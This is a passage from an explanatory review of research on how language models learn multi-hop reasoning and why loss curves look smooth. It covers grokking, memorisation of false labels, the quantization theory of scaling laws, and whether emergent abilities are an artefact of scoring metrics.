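| Generalisation to an isolated first fact | Start from an isolated fact and continue with a familiar one | Many more familiar facts than isolated ones, with the familiar facts also shown on their own |

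The network never learned to use an isolated fact in the second hop.

To find out what the second stage requires, Ye and colleagues removed all the single facts and trained the network only on two-hop questions. It still generalised, but later. They then picked some facts and removed every training question that used them as the second hop, keeping questions that used them in other positions. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, and its other scores did not change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops became usable earlier.

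The network learned to use facts in second position more or less individually. If it had learned a general rule for chaining facts, it could have applied that rule to any fact it knew. This counts against the idea that a model suddenly learns to reason in general.

The third stage appeared when 80% of the facts were familiar, but not when 50% or 30% were. Ye and colleagues attribute this stage to an overlap between single-fact and two-hop training examples. A transformer reads from left to right, so it processes "Ann, neighbour" identically whether the example ends there or continues with "boss". Training on single facts therefore also shapes how it processes the first half of two-hop questions. Ye and colleagues call the model's success illusory because it comes from this overlap. That seems too harsh, since the gradual-replacement answer says that circuits reuse one computation in different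 settings.

They also found direct evidence of reuse. Suppose the network is working out the boss of Ann's neighbour, and a researcher replaces the bridge entity, Ann's neighbour, with Dan's doctor, taken from another question. If the second lookup is reusable, the network should name the boss of Dan's doctor. It did so in the later stages, mostly when the swap was made in the middle layers, and almost never during memorisation.

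The logit lens alone would have been misleading, because it recovered the right bridge entity for 92% of familiar facts during memorisation, when the network could not yet answer new questions. What changed was how consistently the network represented each bridge entity. The numbers for Ben at first differed from one question to another, then became more alike over training. In a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter network, this consistency did not rise in step with accuracy, which suggests that the network still had to learn the second lookup.

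Part of the long delay comes from the data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied networks that reuse their layers. Such a network ordinarily fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps but needed a million to answer reliably about isolated facts. When the researchers added training questions that used those facts in both positions, the network reached the same circuit within 300,000 steps. They argue that the reasoning path forms early and that later training connects more facts to it.

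He and colleagues also produced a network whose scores looked like grokking, although the logit lens detected no bridge entity behind its answers. The lens can miss a bridge entity, since Ye and colleagues found that networks sometimes stop representing it in a form the lens can read. But the network trained by He and colleagues also failed to combine newly added facts with old ones, so it probably lacked the usual circuit. A late rise in test scores is therefore not enough to show that a reasoning circuit has formed.

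### False answers that depend on the rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on data with some false answers. Their findings differ considerably from the simplest version of replacement, in which memory and reasoning are separate mechanisms and training moves the network from the first to the second.

One task was adding four-digit numbers. The researchers gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums false answers in which every digit was wrong. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training data gave 7143. No rule of addition would produce these answers, so the network could only memorise them. The researchers mainly tracked the first digit of each answer.

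In this experiment, the network generalised before it memorised. By step 4,000, it gave the true first digit for almost all the falsely labelled sums, although it had never seen their true answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the false digits instead. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still answered new sums correctly. A similar pattern appeared on two-hop questions.

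The network could do both because it still calculated the true answer and replaced it with the false one only near the end. At the third of its four layers, the logit lens showed the true first digit in about half of the falsely labelled sums and the false digit in about a tenth. By the last layer, the false digit had almost completely replaced the true one. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network usually completed the rest of the true answer.

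Much of this came from small changes to existing neurons. One neuron was highly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The sum 3536 + 4028 is 7564, within the second range, but its training label was 6108. After the network memorised that label, the neuron's activity on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern of activity changed little. When Du and colleagues restored the MLP activity from before memorisation, the network stopped giving many of the false answers it had memorised but still added correctly.

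On two-hop questions, recalling the false answers depended on the reasoning circuit, although a network could go directly from the question to its false label without finding the bridge entity. When the researchers removed the bridge entity from the network's internal numbers, it became substantially worse at recalling false answers. The effect was even larger on new questions with true answers.

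These results show that a model can learn a general mechanism first and then use it to build memorised answers. They don't refute replacement for answers that a rule could produce, because a false label always needs its own storage and no more efficient circuit could replace it. Du and colleagues also point out that in grokking, memorisation comes before generalisation. The order seems to depend on the task and the data.

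Memorisation can also help reasoning directly. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that a language model's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 14% to 36% when it first memorised one of the two relations. This makes sense if the second step needs a reliable result from the first.

### Sudden or gradual?

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, says that the ability tends to appear "suddenly rather than continuously" and that a memorising circuit is "gradually replaced" by a more efficient one. It cites Wang and colleagues for both claims.

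The two statements are compatible because the first is about accuracy and the second is about mechanism. Wang and colleagues describe the changes in causal strength during grokking as "monotone and smooth". But a circuit can add more and more to the right token's score without changing the model's answer until that score becomes the highest. If this happens for many questions at around the same time, accuracy jumps.

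Even accuracy improved too gradually in this experiment to be described with the word "suddenly". The network fitted its training data in about 2% of the time it took to become almost perfect on new questions. The graph comparing different ratios has a logarithmic axis, like the one that made the division network's improvement look sudden. Success also depended on particular second facts, which suggests that it spread across questions over time.

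The survey's conclusion is about large language models, but the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues mainly used small transformers trained on invented facts. The survey shares two authors with Ye and colleagues' study, so their agreement is not independent support.

### What invented facts leave out

The advantage of invented facts is that researchers know exactly what the network has seen. Natural text offers shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without working out the year. Such shortcuts make tests harder to interpret and may reduce the need for a real two-hop circuit during training.

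It is also unclear whether natural text connects facts often enough. Ye and colleagues argue that their ratio of 7.2 questions per fact is plausible for real training data. Pan and colleagues cite Abramov and colleagues, who found that natural text collections often have too few combined facts to trigger the transition, though adding artificial ones can help.

Full-scale models behave differently with invented and natural facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four existing language models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance at combining two invented facts from separate documents, but they could combine two facts that had appeared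 in the same document, or an invented fact with a natural one from pretraining.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to force one of the models, Llama 3 8B, to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second ones. The model still failed, so having the facts in the right order is not always enough.

Newer models are much better at answering questions that combine natural facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini's question was followed by a string of filler numbers, which apparently allowed it to do more computation, and without them it got 46%. Greenblatt chose the questions to make shortcuts unlikely, so these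 models probably do chain facts internally. But comparing finished models doesn't show whether any of them learned to do so gradually.

The small experiments also repeat their data far more than pretraining does. At a ratio of 7.2, Wang and colleagues' network had about 313,600 training examples and processed 512 at each step. It went through the data about 23 times before fitting it, and more than 1,100 times before generalising almost perfectly. Most text in pretraining is new, so a model has much less opportunity to memorise each example before a circuit forms.

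Finally, each of these networks learned only one kind of reasoning. In pretraining, a model learns to recall, compare and chain facts at the same time, along with everything else in its text. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks for two-hop questions and comparisons, so we can't tell from their results whether a model that learned both would use the same lookup for each.

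## Can many small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve, and do real models show them?

Small networks often learn a task abruptly, but the average loss of a large language model falls smoothly and predictably. Each time developers make a model ten times larger and train it on enough text, the loss shrinks by roughly the same proportion, a relationship called a power law. Researchers have measured such regularities, known as scaling laws, for model size, amount of data and length of training.

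Average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of a huge number of small jumps. Each jump happens when the model learns a quantum, an all-or-nothing piece of knowledge or skill such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm.

### From jumps to a power law

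The theory makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text depends on a long list of quanta, and a model's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model or a longer run simply gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

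Under the third assumption, the share of tokens that need the kth quantum is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes all the shares add up to one.

In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one quantum. Its loss is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. If the model has learned the first n quanta, only the tokens that need a later one still have the higher loss, so the average loss is

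L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …].

An integral approximates the sum in brackets well and gives n^−α/(αζ(α+1)). The loss above the floor a is therefore proportional to n^−α, a power law.

If α = 0.5, the second quantum is needed about 35% as often as the first, and the hundredth a thousandth as often. Each tenfold rise in n multiplies the remaining loss by 10^−0.5, or about 32%. Both percentages in the table are shares of the removable loss before a model learns any quanta.

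| Quanta learned | Removable loss still left | Fall from learning the next quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.038% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.0012% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 0.00004% |

Every quantum still produces a jump, but after the first few hundred the jumps are too small to see in the average.

Michaud and colleagues relate quanta to model size by assuming that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model ten times larger then learns ten times as many quanta, so the loss falls with model size by the same exponent, α, as it does with the number of quanta. Increasing the data tenfold helps less, because later quanta appear in the text more rarely and the model needs a minimum number of examples of each. With α = 0.5, learning ten times as many quanta takes about 32 times as much text. The exponent for data is α/(α+1), or one third in this example. The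 theory gives the same exponent for training steps, if the time a quantum takes to learn is inversely proportional to its frequency. Researchers can check these relations between exponents.

### Five hundred parity tasks in one network

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task they call multitask sparse parity. One network has to learn 500 of the odd-or-even tasks that Barak and colleagues had studied one at a time. Each input has 500 control bits, and the only one that is on identifies the task. The other 100 bits are random, and three of them determine the answer for that task. The researchers set α to 0.4, which makes the most common task about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

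On each task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average over all tasks fell smoothly. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied the network size from 10 to 500 neurons, or the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. Networks solved more of the tasks when they were larger or had more training examples, roughly in order of the tasks' frequency, and each task had a rough threshold below which networks failed to learn it.

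This result shows that jumps can produce a smooth power law, but not that they do so when models learn language. Michaud and colleagues built the separate tasks and their power-law frequencies into the data, and chose a type of task that networks were already known to learn abruptly.

Even under these conditions, the measured exponent for training steps was 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29. Part of the reason is that rare tasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time was proportional to task frequency to the power of −0.81, where the theory assumes −1. Using −0.81 in the theory's formula raises the prediction only to 0.35, so something else must also have contributed.

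Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging across tasks can smooth a loss curve. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of varying frequency, each depending on two bits. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in loss on the median task.

They also built 32 tasks that each need two skills. Each task combined its own parity with a parity shared by all the tasks, and the answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only a task's own parity can answer half the questions with certainty, because the answer must be 1 when that parity is 0. On the other half it has to guess, so its loss there is one bit and its average loss should be half a bit. In the task the researchers describe in detail, the loss dropped to about that level, stayed there, and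 dropped again when the network learned the shared parity. A task that draws on several quanta can therefore have a loss curve with several steps, and with enough steps the curve would look smooth.

Another of their experiments varied how common the combined tasks were in the data. When they were only slightly more common than the simpler tasks they built on, the network learned the simpler ones first, as it would if it reused them. When they were five times as common, the network learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the simpler skill. How common the tasks are can therefore determine whether a network builds on shared parts, but abrupt learning doesn't show that it does, since both networks learned in jumps.

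### Sharp and smooth tokens in the Pythia models

For real language, Michaud and colleagues used seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. Michaud and colleagues compared their losses on about 10 million tokens of new text. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cut the loss by about 17%. The largest model did not fit the curve.

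The researchers then plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size. More often, it fell at several sizes, and for some tokens it fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues explain the difference with terms from genetics, where a monogenic trait, such as cystic fibrosis, depends on one gene and a polygenic trait depends on many. A token is monogenic if one quantum determines how well the model predicts it, so its loss drops once. It is polygenic if many quanta each help a little, so its loss falls in several small drops that blur into a slope. On this reading, most tokens in ordinary text are polygenic.

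The explanation is reasonable, since predicting a word may well require grammar, facts and an understanding of the topic. But it also makes the theory very hard to refute. No single curve could contradict it, because a sharp curve is interpreted as one quantum and a smooth curve as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that treating the whole process as smooth might be simpler.

The sharp curves are also open to doubt because there were only seven model sizes, with one training run each, so an apparent jump could be an accident of one run. Even a real jump would not show how any one network learned, because the curves compare separate networks. The overall distribution of losses on real tokens gives no clear support either, since it did not split into two groups like the solved and unsolved tasks in the parity experiment.

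Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how changing each weight would affect the loss on each token. Tokens that depend on the same part of the network should have similar lists of effects, so the researchers grouped the tokens by how similar their lists were. Many of the groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

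If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08, to match the scaling law. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the two are compatible. But the method is crude. On the parity tasks, where the correct exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. It also assumes that each token needs only one quantum, which conflicts with the finding that most tokens look polygenic.

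Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, offer a way to avoid that conflict by splitting up the loss on a single example. Between two checkpoints, a network's weights move in many directions at once. The researchers estimate how much of the change in an example's loss comes from movement in each direction, and track each part separately. If two skills depend on different directions, a smooth curve for one example can separate into two curves that fall at different times.

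They tested this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions. Grouping by the separated curves also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. This is good evidence that a single example can benefit from several micro-skills that the model learns at different times, and that these skills may not be visible in the ordinary loss.

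The result from Kangaslahti and colleagues is weaker evidence that the model learns each skill abruptly. They date a breakthrough by the point where a curve's fall speeds up the most, and nearly any falling curve has such a point, even one that falls slowly.

### Doubts about the theory, including Michaud's own

The relations between exponents should be the easiest part of the theory to test, but they fit the measurements poorly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory is accurate for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, as it did on the parity tasks. On the Pythia models, the theory seems to overestimate it. An exponent of 0.083 for model size implies 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06.

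*Physics of Skill Learning* compares Michaud's theory with a "Domino" model, in which some skills start to form only when others are complete. The Domino model predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps, which is closer to published results, according to the paper. Both models assume that skills are discrete, so a better fit for the Domino model would be evidence against Michaud's account of when skills form, but not against the existence of quanta. Neither model can be complete, because both predict no improvement with model size if the frequency of the k-th most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k, as is roughly true of words.

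In a January 2026 essay, Michaud set out his own doubts about the theory and retreated to a "weak" version of it. He wrote that networks can make partial progress on a skill, and that the amount depends on the random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. He also acknowledged that the scaling exponents do not fit and that he had no experiment that would refute the theory.

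Partial progress seems the most serious of these doubts, because it contradicts the assumption that a model has either learned a quantum or not. A wrong exponent might only mean that some quanta take more parameters or more time than others, which would still fit the basic theory. Michaud could answer that a half-learned skill is two smaller quanta, one of which the model has learned, but the same answer would work for any half-learned skill, which is why the theory is so hard to refute.

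Researchers still use the theory as a simplified model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that network designs capable of a wider range of computations should improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how model size and data interact. The original 2023 theory handled this interaction badly because it assumed that whichever of the two was scarcer set the number of quanta, when in practice developers can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. The usefulness of these formulas is weak evidence that quanta exist, because a theory of smooth learning might lead to similar ones.

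### A step fitted to every token

The largest test on real text so far comes mainly from researchers at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, a different group from the one that studied two-hop questions, carried out more than 110 training runs. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in text that they had kept out of training, along three axes:

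| What they varied | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model size, 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs at one model size, 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

The paper's headline figures of 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens therefore come from different experiments. Only the first row has measurements of a model over the course of training. In the other two, researchers compare separately trained networks, as Michaud and colleagues did with Pythia.

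To each token's loss, Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs from a high level down to a low one:

loss at time t ≈ final level + drop × [1 − 1/(1 + e^−λ(t−τ))].

They call the centre of the fall, τ, the token's learning time. The size of the fall measures how much the prediction improved, and λ measures how sharply it improved. They also allowed curves that rise, because a model sometimes gets worse at predicting a token.

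They then counted how many tokens had each learning time. This count, the learning-time spectrum, roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. Next they divided the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and lined up the centres of their falls. The average fall had nearly the same shape in every group.

They used those two results to try to rebuild the overall loss curve. They replaced each token's own fall in loss with the average fall, placed it at that token's learning time, and added up the falls. The sum closely matched how fast the real loss fell on all three axes. They repeated the test on much smaller models, with 19 million parameters, using various mixtures of text and ways of dividing it into tokens. The reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in how fast the loss fell.

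Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaling law comes mainly from when a model learns each token, and much less from differences in how it learns them. In a supporting experiment on artificial data, they trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions with remainders, at ten levels of difficulty. When all levels were equally common, each answer's loss fell over a limited stretch of training, but the average loss followed nearly a straight line instead of a power law. The shape of the average curve therefore seems to depend on the mix of easy and hard material.

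In real text, the models on average learned to predict tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those involving mathematics and factual knowledge, and then those involving explicit reasoning, question answering and code. They learned tokens that could be predicted from the last few words earlier than those that required a long stretch of context. We would expect this order if reasoning builds on simpler skills, but also if reasoning and code are harder or contain rarer patterns, regardless of what the model learned before.

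### Speeding up training with learning times

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to adjust the mixture of training text. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of possible training text. They then ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They went back to step 2,000 and continued training with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The loss on new text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

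In the arithmetic experiment, which allowed more precise selection of examples, the same approach reached a given loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Loss on individual answers fell earlier but no more steeply. This fits the view that changing the data mainly affects when learning happens.

The gains show that learning times contain useful information, but the gains don't depend on learning being abrupt. Any reliable estimate of which passages a model is about to get better at should help. In a second experiment on real text, the researchers predicted each passage's future loss with a smooth power law, and training was about 12% faster.

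### How wide are the steps?

Whether a fall in a curve counts as a jump depends on how long it takes compared with the whole of training. Finding a learning time is not evidence of a jump, because a sigmoid fitted to a falling curve always has a centre, whether the curve drops in a moment or declines over the entire run.

A sigmoid takes about 4.4/λ units of time to get from 10% to 90% of its drop. The median λ that Wang and colleagues report is 0.313, which gives about 14 units, but they don't state the unit. If it were a billion tokens, a typical fall would take about 5% of the 300-billion-token run, which most people would call fast, but if it were larger, the fall could be a slow decline. Other researchers can settle this because Wang and colleagues have released their code and the loss curves of a million tokens.

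The match between the average of the fitted curves and the real average is also weak evidence that individual tokens are learned in clear steps. The two averages will agree even if many tokens have no clear step, as long as the errors in the individual fits mostly cancel out.

The similar shape of early and late falls is better evidence. If each token's loss followed its own power law, stretched according to the token's difficulty, the loss on a token learned ten times later should take about ten times as long to fall. Wang and colleagues found that falls lasted roughly the same time throughout training, so late falls were short compared with the time that had already passed. But this comparison uses averages over large groups of tokens, which can look alike even when the individual tokens behave very differently.

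The method also fits only one fall per token. If a token's loss drops three times, the fitted sigmoid captures the main drop or smooths over all three. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models improved on most tokens at several model sizes, which a single-step fit can't confirm or refute.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports a different result from similar data. It describes training runs of OLMo-2, an open language model, with various amounts of text. The loss curves for individual tokens were noisy and had no obvious shape in common, and power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. The smooth overall curve appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. Both studies found that the average hides much variety, but they differ on whether a typical token's curve has a step. A step and a power law may both fit a noisy curve tolerably well. A fair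 comparison would fit a sigmoid and a power law to the same tokens, using some of the checkpoints, and test which better predicts the loss at the others.

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* offers another explanation of the power law, one that needs no distribution of skills. It attributes the slow improvement of language models to the function that converts scores into probabilities and to the loss itself, both standard parts of their design. When one next word is nearly certain, the model must give it a probability close to one. As the probability gets closer to one, the signal that drives learning fades, and the loss falls as a power law of training time with an exponent of one third. The quantization model gives the same exponent for training steps when α is 0.5, so even a precise measurement of the overall curve might not distinguish the two explanations.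 The arithmetic experiment suggests that the mixture of data also matters, at least in a small model, and both causes could operate at once.

### Does a step in the loss mean a new circuit?

Even a sharp fall in a token's loss doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has just formed. Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one new computation, or from several that arrive together or are each partly complete. A circuit could also strengthen over a long period and affect the prediction only near the end, as the relevant weights do in sparse parity. And a model can get better at predicting a word through changes unrelated to reasoning.

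In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with 124 million parameters each and followed the loss on a million tokens of new text. They counted a token as learned once its loss was halfway between the level of random guessing and the lowest level it reached. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits. If a word makes up one token in 200, a model that has learned only this frequency and ignores the context has a loss of 7.6 bits on it, which is already past the halfway point.

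Token frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in when the models learned a token, measured on a logarithmic scale. The quantization model implies that models learn common things first, but so would almost any other theory of learning. The models' predictions first resembled simple word frequencies, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, then those of longer sequences. Chang and colleagues note that a model can reach the same loss on a token at two points in training with different internal strategies, relying first on frequency and later on something more sophisticated. The gradual-replacement answer depends on that change of strategy, which the token's loss wouldn't reveal.

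These studies do show that the timing of the falls is at least partly systematic. The five models started from different random weights and were trained on the text in different orders, but a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of the curves for other tokens. Many sudden improvements, and many sudden setbacks, recurred in all the runs. Chang and colleagues infer that the text a model has just been trained on can't be responsible for these shared changes, since it differed between runs. They argue that a model has to reach a certain state before it can learn some things, so some abilities depend on earlier ones.

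Wang and colleagues saw similarly stable timing in three runs of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, though they show it only for selected tokens. In their arithmetic experiment, two runs with different mixtures of easy and hard examples learned the answers in similar orders (correlation 0.87), although the exact order was less consistent for answers learned later. The correlation covers only the 5,955 of 10,000 test examples whose fall in loss occurred within the observed period in both runs.

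In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested testing whether the jumps they saw in the Pythia models were real by training several models of each size with different random seeds and averaging their losses on a token. The jump would be genuine if the average still dropped sharply at one size, but might have been an accident of a single run if the average fell smoothly.

The stable timing is encouraging for the theory, because averaging runs preserves a fall that happens at the same time in each. But the timing was measured over the course of training, while the proposed test compares models of different sizes. Neither result would show whether the learning is all-or-nothing. A fast but continuous improvement would look just as stable as a true jump if it happened at the same time in every run. And if every model learned a skill in one jump, but the size at which this happened varied by chance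 between seeds, the average over seeds would still be smooth.

Michaud's later worry about partial progress is separate from the question of timing. Two runs could improve at the same step, with one mastering the skill and the other getting only halfway. To detect this, researchers have to look at how far each run gets instead of averaging the runs. They also have to check inside the network whether the half-successful model has a weaker version of the same circuit or a different circuit.

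## Are sudden jumps in test scores produced by the way they are measured?

Claims that models suddenly learn to reason mostly rest on test scores, not on the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities on which smaller models scored no better than chance. They argued that nobody could have predicted these emergent abilities by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

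On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Writing out intermediate steps helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

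These sizes are out of date, and they depended on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which a newer 62-billion-parameter model beat chance, although two models more than twice its size had not. The tested sizes were also far apart. Google's PaLM models, for instance, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so an apparent jump from one model to the next could have been a gradual improvement across the sizes in between. Researchers then disputed whether such jumps reflect any sudden change in the models.

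### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that a score with no credit for partly correct answers could disguise steady improvement. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this into a general explanation, and called many emergent abilities a mirage. It rests on the same calculation as the earlier example of six-digit sums: if a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens right is p^L. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

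| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A test with few questions makes the rise look even sharper. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model with no ability.

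Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the share of perfect answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

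They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under one of two scores, which count exact matches or correct multiple-choice answers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other tasks used the same two scores. More convincingly, the researchers could produce a jump themselves by changing the score. Networks that improved smoothly at classifying single images seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they were scored on getting several in a row right.

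The formula is only an approximation, as the researchers say, because errors are not independent. A missed carry can make several digits of a sum wrong. If the tokens in an answer were always all right or all wrong, the score for whole answers would equal the score for single tokens, and the jump would disappear.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied, much as Windows on Theory did, that people often need the whole answer to be right. That is a good reason to care about the jump, but it doesn't show that anything jumped inside the model. More relevant is his evidence that the loss itself bent sharply at one model size on a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet. He also pointed out that some scores with partial credit jump too. This is weaker evidence, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in simulations that two common partial-credit scores,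 BLEU and ROUGE, fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

### Better probabilities without better answers

Multiplying probabilities can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests where the answer is a single letter. Researchers usually count an answer as right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. This scoring is still all-or-nothing, since a tiny change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo instead scored LaMDA with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options.

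However, a model can give the right option a higher probability without learning anything about which option is right. Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options on three BIG-Bench tasks. Among the smaller models, both rose together with model size, and accuracy stayed near chance. At a certain size the two diverged, and accuracy rose substantially.

Wei and colleagues explain that the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers can both rise, even though the options' probabilities add up to one, because larger models give less extreme probabilities. On a question with two options, a model that puts 0.99 on one of them at random has an average loss of 2.31, and a model that gives each 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, but both are right half the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, can also improve without any gain in accuracy. With four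 options, a model that puts all its probability on a random one averages 1.5, while one that gives each option a quarter gets 0.75.

A model can also lower its loss by learning the format of the test, if researchers measure probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model first gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 0.001, then learns that one of them must come next and gives each 0.25. Its loss on the right answer falls from 6.9 to 1.4, but it is still guessing. Smooth progress before a jump may therefore come from learning something other than the skill being tested.

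*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. It covers five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, the probabilities that models assigned to the right and wrong options, measured over the whole vocabulary, tended to rise together as training compute increased. This could happen because models learned the format first, or because they got better at recognising which words suit the topic.

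The main aim of that study was to find out why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely models' scores tracked the computing power used to train them. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, only 40% did. Accuracy tracked computing power even less closely.

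Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If the right option out of four has a probability of 0.4, the model picks it when the others have 0.2 each, but not when one of them has 0.6. A researcher therefore has to predict the probability of every option, and the errors don't cancel out over many questions. Switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, did not help. All three researchers who wrote the mirage paper worked on this study, and it narrows their earlier conclusion considerably, because a score can be continuous and still be unpredictable.

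An average score can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions changes. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six datasets by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it got better, while performance on the easiest improved, dipped and then improved steadily. These trends can offset each other, keeping the average almost flat until both groups improve together.

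### Do abilities appear below a certain loss?

Model size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a large one trained on little. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

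On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of math word problems in English and Chinese versions), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 11%.

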